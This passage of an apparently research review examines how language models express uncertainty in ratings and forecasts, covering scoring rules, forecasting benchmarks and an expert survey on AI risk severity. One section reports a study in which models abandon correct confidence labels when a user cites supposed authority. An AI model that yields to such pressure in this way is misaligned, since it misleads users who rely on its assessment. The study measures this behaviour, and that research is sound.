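Lin then used 40 labelled participants to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of them. Average accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, a modest result because flagging nobody would have been right for about 70% of people. The correction reduced disagreement between two raters from 40% of participants to 20%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in ranking, which a new threshold cannot change. When Lin made every rater flag the same number of people, two raters still differed on 18% of participants.

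The corrections also didn't always work on new interviews. Lin applied the offsets estimated on these interviews to 86 others, which had an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. The median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had screened positive. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better.

### Confidence labels under pressure from a user

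What a user says can also shift a model's ratings. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* used 770 claims from US National Climate Assessments, whose writers label their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The study asked 19 open models for each claim's label and recorded the token probabilities of the four options. In some runs, the user pushed for a label far from the correct one, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence weak.

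Without supporting evidence, this appeal to authority reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Under the same pressure, adding the report's evidence, its research gaps and its explanation of the confidence label raised both above 56%. Adding only some of this material could lower accuracy further. Gemma 3 12B fell from 26.9% with the claim alone to 11.7% when the prompt included the evidence and research gaps but not the explanation.

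Unlike accuracy, the RPS measures how far a model moved. Suppose the correct label is "high" and the user insists on "low". A model that shifts its probabilities to (0, 0.05, 0.80, 0.15), ordered from "very high" to "low", scores 0.93, and one that shifts to (0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.80) scores 1.54. Accuracy counts each as one wrong answer. In the experiment, the RPS rose under the most damaging kinds of pressure, so the models' errors became larger as well as more frequent.

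Always answering "high" would be correct for 53.9% of the claims in this test. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, had 54.2% accuracy with and without the appeal to authority, so its stability is poor evidence that it resists pressure. A forecaster who always reported the four label frequencies would have an RPS of 0.371.

Some models remained nearly certain when they were wrong. Qwen2.5 32B was right on only 36% of claims under the appeal to authority, but its distributions stayed very narrow in every condition. Their average spread was about that of a distribution with 91% on one label and 9% on the next.

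### The effect of the grading scale

The range of a rating scale also affects ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured the absolute agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating, where 1 means the two always match.

| Scale | Agreement | Average error, as a share of the scale |
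|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The best scale varied by task, with agreement highest on 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are and on 0 to 10 for open-ended answers, where it reached only 0.570. Each comparison used 25 items, so small differences mean little. The experiment also doesn't show that five levels are better than ten, because raters could use fractions on every scale.

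The choice of scale can matter much more when counting serious cases. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models put between 8% and 52% of texts in the highest toxicity category, and the share varied with the scale. Human annotators put 43% there. For political leaning, models put 44% to 67% of texts in the middle category, compared with 19% for human annotators. The researchers caution that the annotators may have followed different instructions.

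### Stated, token-probability and sampled distributions side by side

The studies above mostly used token probabilities or single ratings. Meister and colleagues tested all three kinds of distribution on their survey questions. To get a sampled distribution, they asked each model for 30 answers in one reply. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. Giving every option the same probability resulted in an average distance of 0.363.

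| Model | Stated | Sampled, 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after a temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Stated distributions were the most accurate for every model. Sampling was at a disadvantage because even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Adjusting the temperature made GPT-3.5's token probabilities almost as accurate as its stated distributions but barely improved Llama's, so near-certainty was probably not the only problem with Llama's token probabilities.

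Supervised correction can remove most of these differences. Kambhatla and colleagues scored how similar each model's distributions were to the human ones, with 100% meaning identical. After correction, stated distributions, repeated sampling and sampling with reworded questions all scored about 85%, although the two sampling methods had started far behind. One to ten labelled distributions could be enough to fit the correction. But the correction adjusts each probability based only on its size, whatever its level, so it can't fix an offset by moving probability to a neighbouring level.

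It is less clear which method works better for the confidence of LLM judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled verdicts, mostly on which of two answers was better. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on questions with a correct answer, stated confidence had the smaller average gap from accuracy, at 0.131 against 0.208 for agreement. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on questions about people's preferences, agreement had the smaller gap, at 0.083 against 0.194 for stated confidence. These were yes/no confidences in a verdict, and none of the three comparisons covers all three kinds of distribution for ordered ratings of individual texts. An evaluator with 20 to 40 labelled texts could compare all three on the scale and model in question.

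## Forecasts of future quantities

An evaluator can compare a model's answer in a rating task with a human label, but the size of a future epidemic or financial loss is unknown until it happens. When the levels of a severity scale are ranges of cases, deaths or dollars, a forecaster can state a distribution over the number itself. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator can grade that distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probability over every possible cut-point.

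### From five quantiles to one score

Nobody can write out a probability for every number, so evaluators often ask for a few quantiles. The p90, for example, is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. The table shows two invented forecasts of weekly disease cases, where the outcome is 1,500.

| Quantile | Cautious forecast | Pinball loss | Steep forecast | Pinball loss |
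|---|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 100 | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| p25 | 200 | 325 | 250 | 312.5 |
| p50 | 400 | 550 | 600 | 450 |
| p75 | 800 | 525 | 2,000 | 125 |
| p90 | 2,000 | 50 | 20,000 | 1,850 |

The pinball loss grades one quantile at a time. If the forecaster states the value q for the quantile level τ and the outcome is y, then

loss = τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

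The steep forecast's p90 is 18,500 above the outcome, so its loss is 0.1 × 18,500 = 1,850. If the outcome had been 18,500 above the p90 instead, the loss would have been 0.9 × 18,500 = 16,650. With these weights, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the p90 they believe. Raising the p90 by one case adds 0.1 to the loss if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 if it is higher, and the expected changes cancel when the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower.

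Averaging the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the CRPS. Using five levels gives an approximation, here 636 for the cautious forecast and 1,151 for the steep one. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, instead join the five points with straight lines and calculate the CRPS of that curve. The five quantiles don't show how far the outer 10% of probability at each end extends. If that probability is placed at the outermost quantiles, the cautious forecast scores 641 and the steep one 990, and 585 of the steep forecast's score comes from the range between 2,000 and 20,000 cases.

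### Strategy games and simulated epidemics

Merrill and colleagues used this score to test whether more capable models are better forecasters. They compared 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on standard benchmarks. Their main statistic is a rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

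Their own benchmark, FBSim, uses computer-played games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. The researchers pause each game at some turn and describe its state in a written report. The models then forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. The games are newly generated, so no model can have seen the outcomes in training.

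The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest of seven horizons and −0.42 at the longest (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). On the four quantities that often fall during a game, the correlation for the 90th percentile (p90) alone went from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed flat. The more capable models had raised their p90 to follow growth that later stopped.

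All four of these quantities had negative correlations at the longest horizon, while the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and the overall score had positive ones. Only the treasury's correlation was statistically significant individually, and the treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. Without the treasury, the correlation for the other three was −0.26 and no longer significant.

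To find out what kind of series causes the reversal, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. The models saw 60 days of rising case numbers, without labels, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every epidemic an intervention later cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The correlation was −0.62. On control series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, it was +0.61, and it was also positive when the drop was permanent. (One appendix calls the control's correlation null, and another gives it as +0.52, but no version is negative.)

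A crash alone therefore doesn't make capable models worse. The experiment didn't include any series that kept accelerating without a crash, where the steeper forecasts would probably have scored well.

Capable models also tend to be larger and to have had more training as assistants. Merrill and colleagues separated the effects of size and assistant training by testing four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These models continued each series of numbers ten times instead of stating quantiles.

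| Llama 3.1 | Raw model: median CRPS | Assistant: median CRPS | Epidemics where the assistant's CRPS was at least 10 times the raw model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger size and assistant training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was far worse than either alone. Neither made forecasts of the straight-line series much worse. For the large assistant, the average CRPS on the epidemic forecasts was about 10¹⁶ even after the researchers removed the most extreme 10% of results at each end. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but the models received only a list of numbers, with no indication of that limit.

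### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The reversal also appeared in several sets of real data.

| Data | Series | Correlation at long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 1,339 seasons | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices from the end of 2005 | 19 US cities | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
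| Influenza, recent surveillance | 50 seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Influenza, explosive years, 1919–1951 | 7 models only | +0.22 (not significant) |

For measles, the correlation was +0.64 at two weeks, crossed zero at about eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16 weeks.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had already ended, so these results can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they include every season with adequate records, mild or severe. But a measles season always peaks and declines, so growth was almost certain to end in these data.

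The influenza result weakly supports the idea that accelerating growth is the trigger. The researchers had specified this trigger before testing either disease, and forecasts for even the explosive influenza epidemics overshot by a median factor of only three. The support is weak because a correlation across seven models has to be very large to be distinguishable from zero.

Naming the data often helped. When the prompt gave the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. One sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the data made no difference for hyperinflation, although four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise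 them, but it then followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

Questions about real risks almost always name the hazard, so the results for unlabelled numbers probably overstate the problem for risk forecasts. However, the hyperinflation result shows that naming the hazard does not always prevent the problem.

### How a single threshold hides the error

An evaluator could score the two invented forecasts only on whether there will be more than 600 cases. The cautious forecast gives this a probability of 37.5% and the steep one 50%. There were 1,500 cases, so the squared errors are 0.39 and 0.25, and the steep forecast scores better. Its CRPS is worse because its p90 was 18,500 cases too high. The squared error doesn't reflect this because it depends on how much probability a forecast puts above 600 cases, but not on how far above.

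FBSim shows the same conflict. On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45. Question format doesn't explain the conflict. Merrill and colleagues also derived yes/no probabilities from the five stated quantiles, setting the threshold at the median outcome. For the four quantities that often fall, the same answers gave a correlation between capability and performance of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

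They recommend evaluating with the CRPS, the log score or yes/no thresholds far up the tail. The log score may miss this error, because it depends only on the probability density at the outcome. In the example, the steep forecast put more density at 1,500 cases than the cautious one (0.00018 against 0.00013 per case), so it also gets a better log score.

A severity scale could also miss the error. On the measles data at 16 weeks, the Brier score favoured more capable models at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. The RPS is a sum of such squared errors, so an RPS with those nine cut-points would probably favour more capable models too. The CRPS reverses this result because it weights errors far above most outcomes by their size in cases.

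For example, if the steep forecast's p90 were 20 million instead of 20,000, its CRPS would rise from 990 to about 650,000, but its probability of more than 10,000 cases would rise only from 18% to 25%. If the top level of a scale starts at 10,000 cases, the RPS would change little. That is acceptable if everyone takes the same precautions above 10,000 cases, but not if a hospital buys beds in proportion to the forecast.

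### How much depends on a few enormous errors

The capable models' higher upper tails were often better calibrated. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the stated p90 on average across the models, when 90% should have. In the strategy games, 61% did. More capable models came closer to 90% in both settings (correlations of +0.54 and +0.53).

Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse CRPS to raised p90s, which worsen the score in the more common cases where the outcome stays low. This explanation doesn't fit the measles figures well, since 79% of outcomes were above the p90. A few enormous overestimates probably account for much of the worse CRPS. Three of the models had an average CRPS above 100,000 on these data, while the Mistral models scored about 400. Computing the CRPS on the logarithm of case counts would shrink such errors and might change the ranking.

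In the strategy games, the reversal kept its sign whichever provider's models the researchers left out. The measles result is less secure, because without the three Mistral models the correlation weakened from −0.40 to −0.20 and was not significant.

Another limitation is that the study did little to test the effect of reasoning. In the experiments with epidemics and prices, the researchers used the minimum effort setting for models that can reason before answering. In the strategy games, they used each model's default, and the correlation among the 11 models that reasoned was −0.56, stronger than for all models but not significant with so few. The researchers reran only three leading models with extended reasoning, on 300 measles series, and the scores at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6.

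### Intervals that miss too often

A simpler way to elicit uncertainty about a number is to ask for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for such intervals on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, whose outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles.

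No model's intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance explains only one or two percentage points of such gaps.

Coverage alone would reward a forecaster who always says "between zero and infinity", so the benchmark also uses the interval score. For a 90% interval, this is

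width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the outcome missed it.

One question asked for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which was 117.6 million ounces. An interval of 120 to 150 would score 78, which is its width of 30 plus 20 times the 2.4 by which it missed. The wider interval of 100 to 160 contains the outcome, so it would score only its width of 60, and lower scores are better. The interval score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the p5 and the p95, so it is proper for the same reason they are. Qin and Andriushchenko apply it to the logarithms of the quantities so that the questions with the largest numbers don't dominate the average.

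Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. It also fell from about 86% on questions where models searched once to 65% where they searched five times, probably because they searched more on harder questions. The average over all questions overstates the models' coverage on the uncertain ones because it includes easier questions, such as how many people had died in a plane crash that had already happened.

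GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify 90%. More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

Each company's newer models generally had better coverage than its older ones. This is consistent with the coverage figures for measles and the strategy games, so more capable models seem to miss less often, even where their rare misses are much larger.

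### Estimates worth about five samples

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on existing rather than future quantities, but ones they can't easily look up. It uses 178 averages and proportions for narrow groups in three datasets, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a given range of blood mercury. Models chose a type of distribution and its parameters for each quantity. The table shows the ratio of their CRPS to that of an estimate based on five randomly chosen records from the group, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse.

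| Model | Company finance | Health | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Even weak estimates were useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with the five records, and the result was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone in about 70% of cases.

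The models were overconfident on health and company finance but underconfident on pay, where their distributions were too wide. A general instruction to be less confident would therefore have made some of these forecasts worse. The models also did worst on pay relative to the five records. They date from 2025 or earlier.

### Overconfident or underconfident

In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, reports the opposite problem in a newer model. It had human experts audit the 130 worst forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025, the agent had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable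 and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and gave that outcome a probability of 8%. The Council adopted one the way the agent had described. The agent also gave a 10% probability to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, and Trump phoned Maduro the next month.

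"Underconfident" here means that the agent had too little confidence in its own argument. In calibration terms, though, the agent was too confident of "no", because a forecast of 8% implies a 92% chance that the event won't happen. In a fourth example, the agent was plainly overconfident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and the peso lost about 5%.

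The audit also couldn't have found underconfidence in the calibration sense. A forecast of 50% never gets a very bad Brier score, so the worst-scoring forecasts are nearly always confident ones that turned out wrong. Measuring calibration would require all of the agent's forecasts, including those where it gave an event an 8% chance and the event didn't happen.

The two findings are therefore compatible, because intervals that are too narrow and probabilities that are too close to zero both give too little probability to surprising outcomes. The steep epidemic forecasts may have a related cause. Models may give too much weight to the default outcome, which is continued growth in a list of rising numbers and usually no change in a news question. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". None of these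 studies tests this explanation.

### Public benchmarks and numerical questions

Much of the evidence that AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters comes from yes/no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench, a public ranking of people and AI systems, contains only yes/no questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in stressing this gap, but Merrill and colleagues, who work at the institute that runs ForecastBench, describe the benchmark the same way. They say that KalshiBench, which draws its questions from a prediction market, also uses only yes/no or threshold scores.

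The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with exceptional forecasting records. It notes that the comparison relies on extrapolation because the human forecasts date from 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions and that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other types of questions.

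Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus include numerical questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score in the table means the professionals did better.

| Question type | Questions, spring 2026 | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
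|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numerical | 21 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The bots improved on every type of question and came out ahead on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on. Metaculus also bases its scores on the log score, which doesn't penalise a forecaster for how far the upper tail extends above the outcome.

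The gap narrowed further in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists among its top findings that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. The top findings give only one figure for all questions, so they don't show whether the bots kept their lead on numerical ones.

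## Surveys of experts and model panels on the severity of AI risks

Forecasting benchmarks rely on questions that can be answered within months. The worst harms AI might cause have no track record, so researchers ask experts about them instead. A survey published in June 2026 collected full probability distributions over a five-level severity scale, so readers can see how much an average or a single probability leaves out.

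### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

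The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the question. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the levels of harm to show how likely each level was from 2025 to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, which assumes no further measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, which assumes unspecified cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

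The scale defines each level for ten areas of harm. The table gives three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
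| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level.

In later rounds, the form was prefilled with each expert's earlier answers and showed histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the points for each level.

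### Results

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was at least 5% for every risk and stayed above 10% for five. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

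| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

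"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means racing that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, but not how accurate the experts are. An average can also hide disagreement. It is 10% whether everyone says 10% or a quarter of the panel says 40% and the rest say 0%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes.

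In a separate question, all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their expertise. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in their picks but twentieth by average severity.

### What an average of level numbers leaves out

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average severity, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ by 4.9 percentage points. The averages match because experts put the rest of the probability for competitive dynamics on somewhat higher levels. Without the catastrophic level, competitive dynamics averages 3.19 and dangerous capabilities 3.08. The intervals for the two probabilities of catastrophe overlap, so the 4.9-point gap may partly be due to chance. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is less likely to be due to chance, yet their average severities differ by only 0.05.

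MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, plots each risk by its average severity level, from 1 to 5, and its probability of causing substantial or worse harm. The chart's worked example has the same probabilities as forecast A. A risk with forecast B would appear milder than one with forecast A and less likely to cause substantial or worse harm (30% against 50%), although its probability of catastrophe is four times as high.

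Equal changes in average severity can correspond to very different changes in expected loss. Suppose each level stands for the middle of its money band on a logarithmic scale: $100,000 for minor harm, $10 million for substantial, $1 billion for severe and $1 trillion for catastrophic. Negligible harm can stand for $1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from severe to catastrophic then raises the expected loss by about $10 billion, while moving one point from negligible to minor raises it by about $1,000. Either move raises the average severity by 0.01.

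On this logarithmic scale, an average of 3.49 corresponds to a loss of about $95 million. The expected loss for dangerous capabilities is about $215 billion, more than 2,000 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the catastrophic level. For competitive dynamics, the expected loss is about $166 billion. Even if every catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the bottom of the catastrophic band, the expected loss for dangerous capabilities would be more than $21 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because experts who chose the catastrophic level may have had deaths or authoritarian rule in mind instead of money.

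### Problems with the level definitions

A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the severe band ends at $10 billion and the catastrophic band starts at $100 billion. The catastrophic band originally started at $10 billion, but experts who tested the scale found this too low, and some estimates already put the annual damage from existing risks above that amount. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold and decided against a sixth level because they thought it would make the task too demanding. Extending the severe band to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level. One panellist asked where to put losses between the two bands. With the band midpoints above, such a loss counts as $1 billion if rated severe and $1 trillion if rated catastrophic.

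The definitions also leave unclear whether losses should be added up over the five years. Several panellists wrote that the catastrophic threshold was $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion by 2030. One of them concluded that AI-enabled scams had already passed it. An expert with the same view of the future who pictured a single $100 billion event would have given a much lower probability.

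It is also unclear whether benefits offset losses. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on this scale, even if society as a whole were better off.

The severity levels are not equivalent across areas of harm either. The border between substantial and severe harm is set at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death, while the catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

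Using the highest level that applies makes catastrophe more likely, because any of the ten areas can reach it. If each area had an independent 2% chance of catastrophic harm, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18%. This helps explain why the results are much higher than those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues note that one such tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths.

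### The pull towards equal shares

The probabilities people state depend partly on how a question divides up the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this effect, called partition dependence, in 2005. On their account, people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. With five levels, they would start at 20% each.

If every expert's answer moves a quarter of the way from their real belief towards 20%, the probability of catastrophe they state is three quarters of the one they believe, plus 5 percentage points.

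| Stated probability of catastrophe | Real belief, if the pull is one quarter |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 12% | 9.3% |
| 21.5% | 22.0% |

A pull of this size would be enough to produce the lowest figure in the study, since no risk was estimated to have less than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. It would barely affect the highest figures, which are already close to 20%.

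The published results are consistent with such a pull but don't establish it. Experts clearly did more than split their points evenly, because an even split would give an average severity of 3.00, and the top five risks averaged 3.44 to 3.49. One panellist, asked about unfair discrimination under business as usual, put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm. The 5% minimum could also come from a minority of very worried experts.

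The mild levels may strengthen the effect. Negligible harm from fraud would mean losses of less than $10,000 over five years, a level panellists could rule out immediately. Someone who excludes the two mildest levels and splits the points evenly among the other three assigns 33% to catastrophe.

To test whether experts are pulled toward giving every level an equal probability, researchers could show half of them the original scale and half a version with the catastrophic level split in two, for example at ten million deaths. The split would raise the equal share for catastrophe as a whole from one fifth to one third. If experts' answers were pulled a quarter of the way toward equal shares, their total probability for catastrophe would rise by 3.3 percentage points. That is less than the margin of error for a single risk, so the researchers would have to combine results for many risks.

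### Caveats and objections

Saeri and colleagues write that the probabilities summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record. In earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each panellist rated the subjects closest to their own work. Of the panellists whose region is known, 79% came from Europe or North America. Because the survey described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, experts may have imagined different policies.

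The paper also describes 10% as only a reference level for comparing risks, and warns that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Yet the study's headline result is the number of risks above that level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument holds only if 10% is roughly right as a forecast, which the paper doesn't claim.

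Another objection concerns the baseline. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the study's leaders, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might have become associated with existing risks. The study can't answer this because its questions didn't cover a world without further AI progress. Some panellists' comments support the concern. One chose environmental harm as a top risk because it was already severe without AI, and another asked whether "harm" meant the total or only the difference that AI makes.

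### What could be scored

Nobody can score the forecasts until the five-year period ends in 2030, and even then it will be difficult because judges will have to decide how much of each harm came from AI. The two scenarios can't both happen, so one set of forecasts will never be tested. The risks also overlap, so a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen could count as a catastrophe under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure at once.

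The panel's average probabilities add up to the number of risks it expected to reach the catastrophic level, whether or not the risks are related. Under business as usual, that number is at least 2.5 out of 24, a prediction that is fairly easy to check. If no risk reaches the catastrophic level, the result counts against the panel, but how strongly depends on how much the risks overlap. The chance of no catastrophe would be at most about 7% if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 78.5% if a single event triggered all of them.

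Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so evaluators could also give each expert a ranked probability score once judges agree on the levels. With only 24 related outcomes, these scores would reveal gross errors, but distinguishing a forecaster who says 5% from one who says 0.5% would take hundreds of events.

Future surveys could add questions that resolve sooner, such as how much a named agency will report in fraud losses for next year. They could also test experts on questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method of expert elicitation gives more weight to experts who do well on such tests.

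### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human experts takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, February 2026) replaces the human experts with language models. Five copies of a model play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another summarises their estimates and reasons, and the five then revise their answers.

The researchers first tested panels on three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. Each panel estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the results of all the other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for using the average of the other agents. Their estimates were also well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.6 to 4.1 points between predicted and actual rates. When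 the researchers hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the benchmarks.

Each panellist also gave a plausible range, and these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. A panel can therefore be accurate on average while its ranges are a poor guide to how wrong it might be. This is a serious weakness for a severity scale, because the probability of catastrophe depends on the width of the distribution.

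Agreement within a panel is also a poor guide to its uncertainty. On a set of questions about ransomware, personas using the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty.

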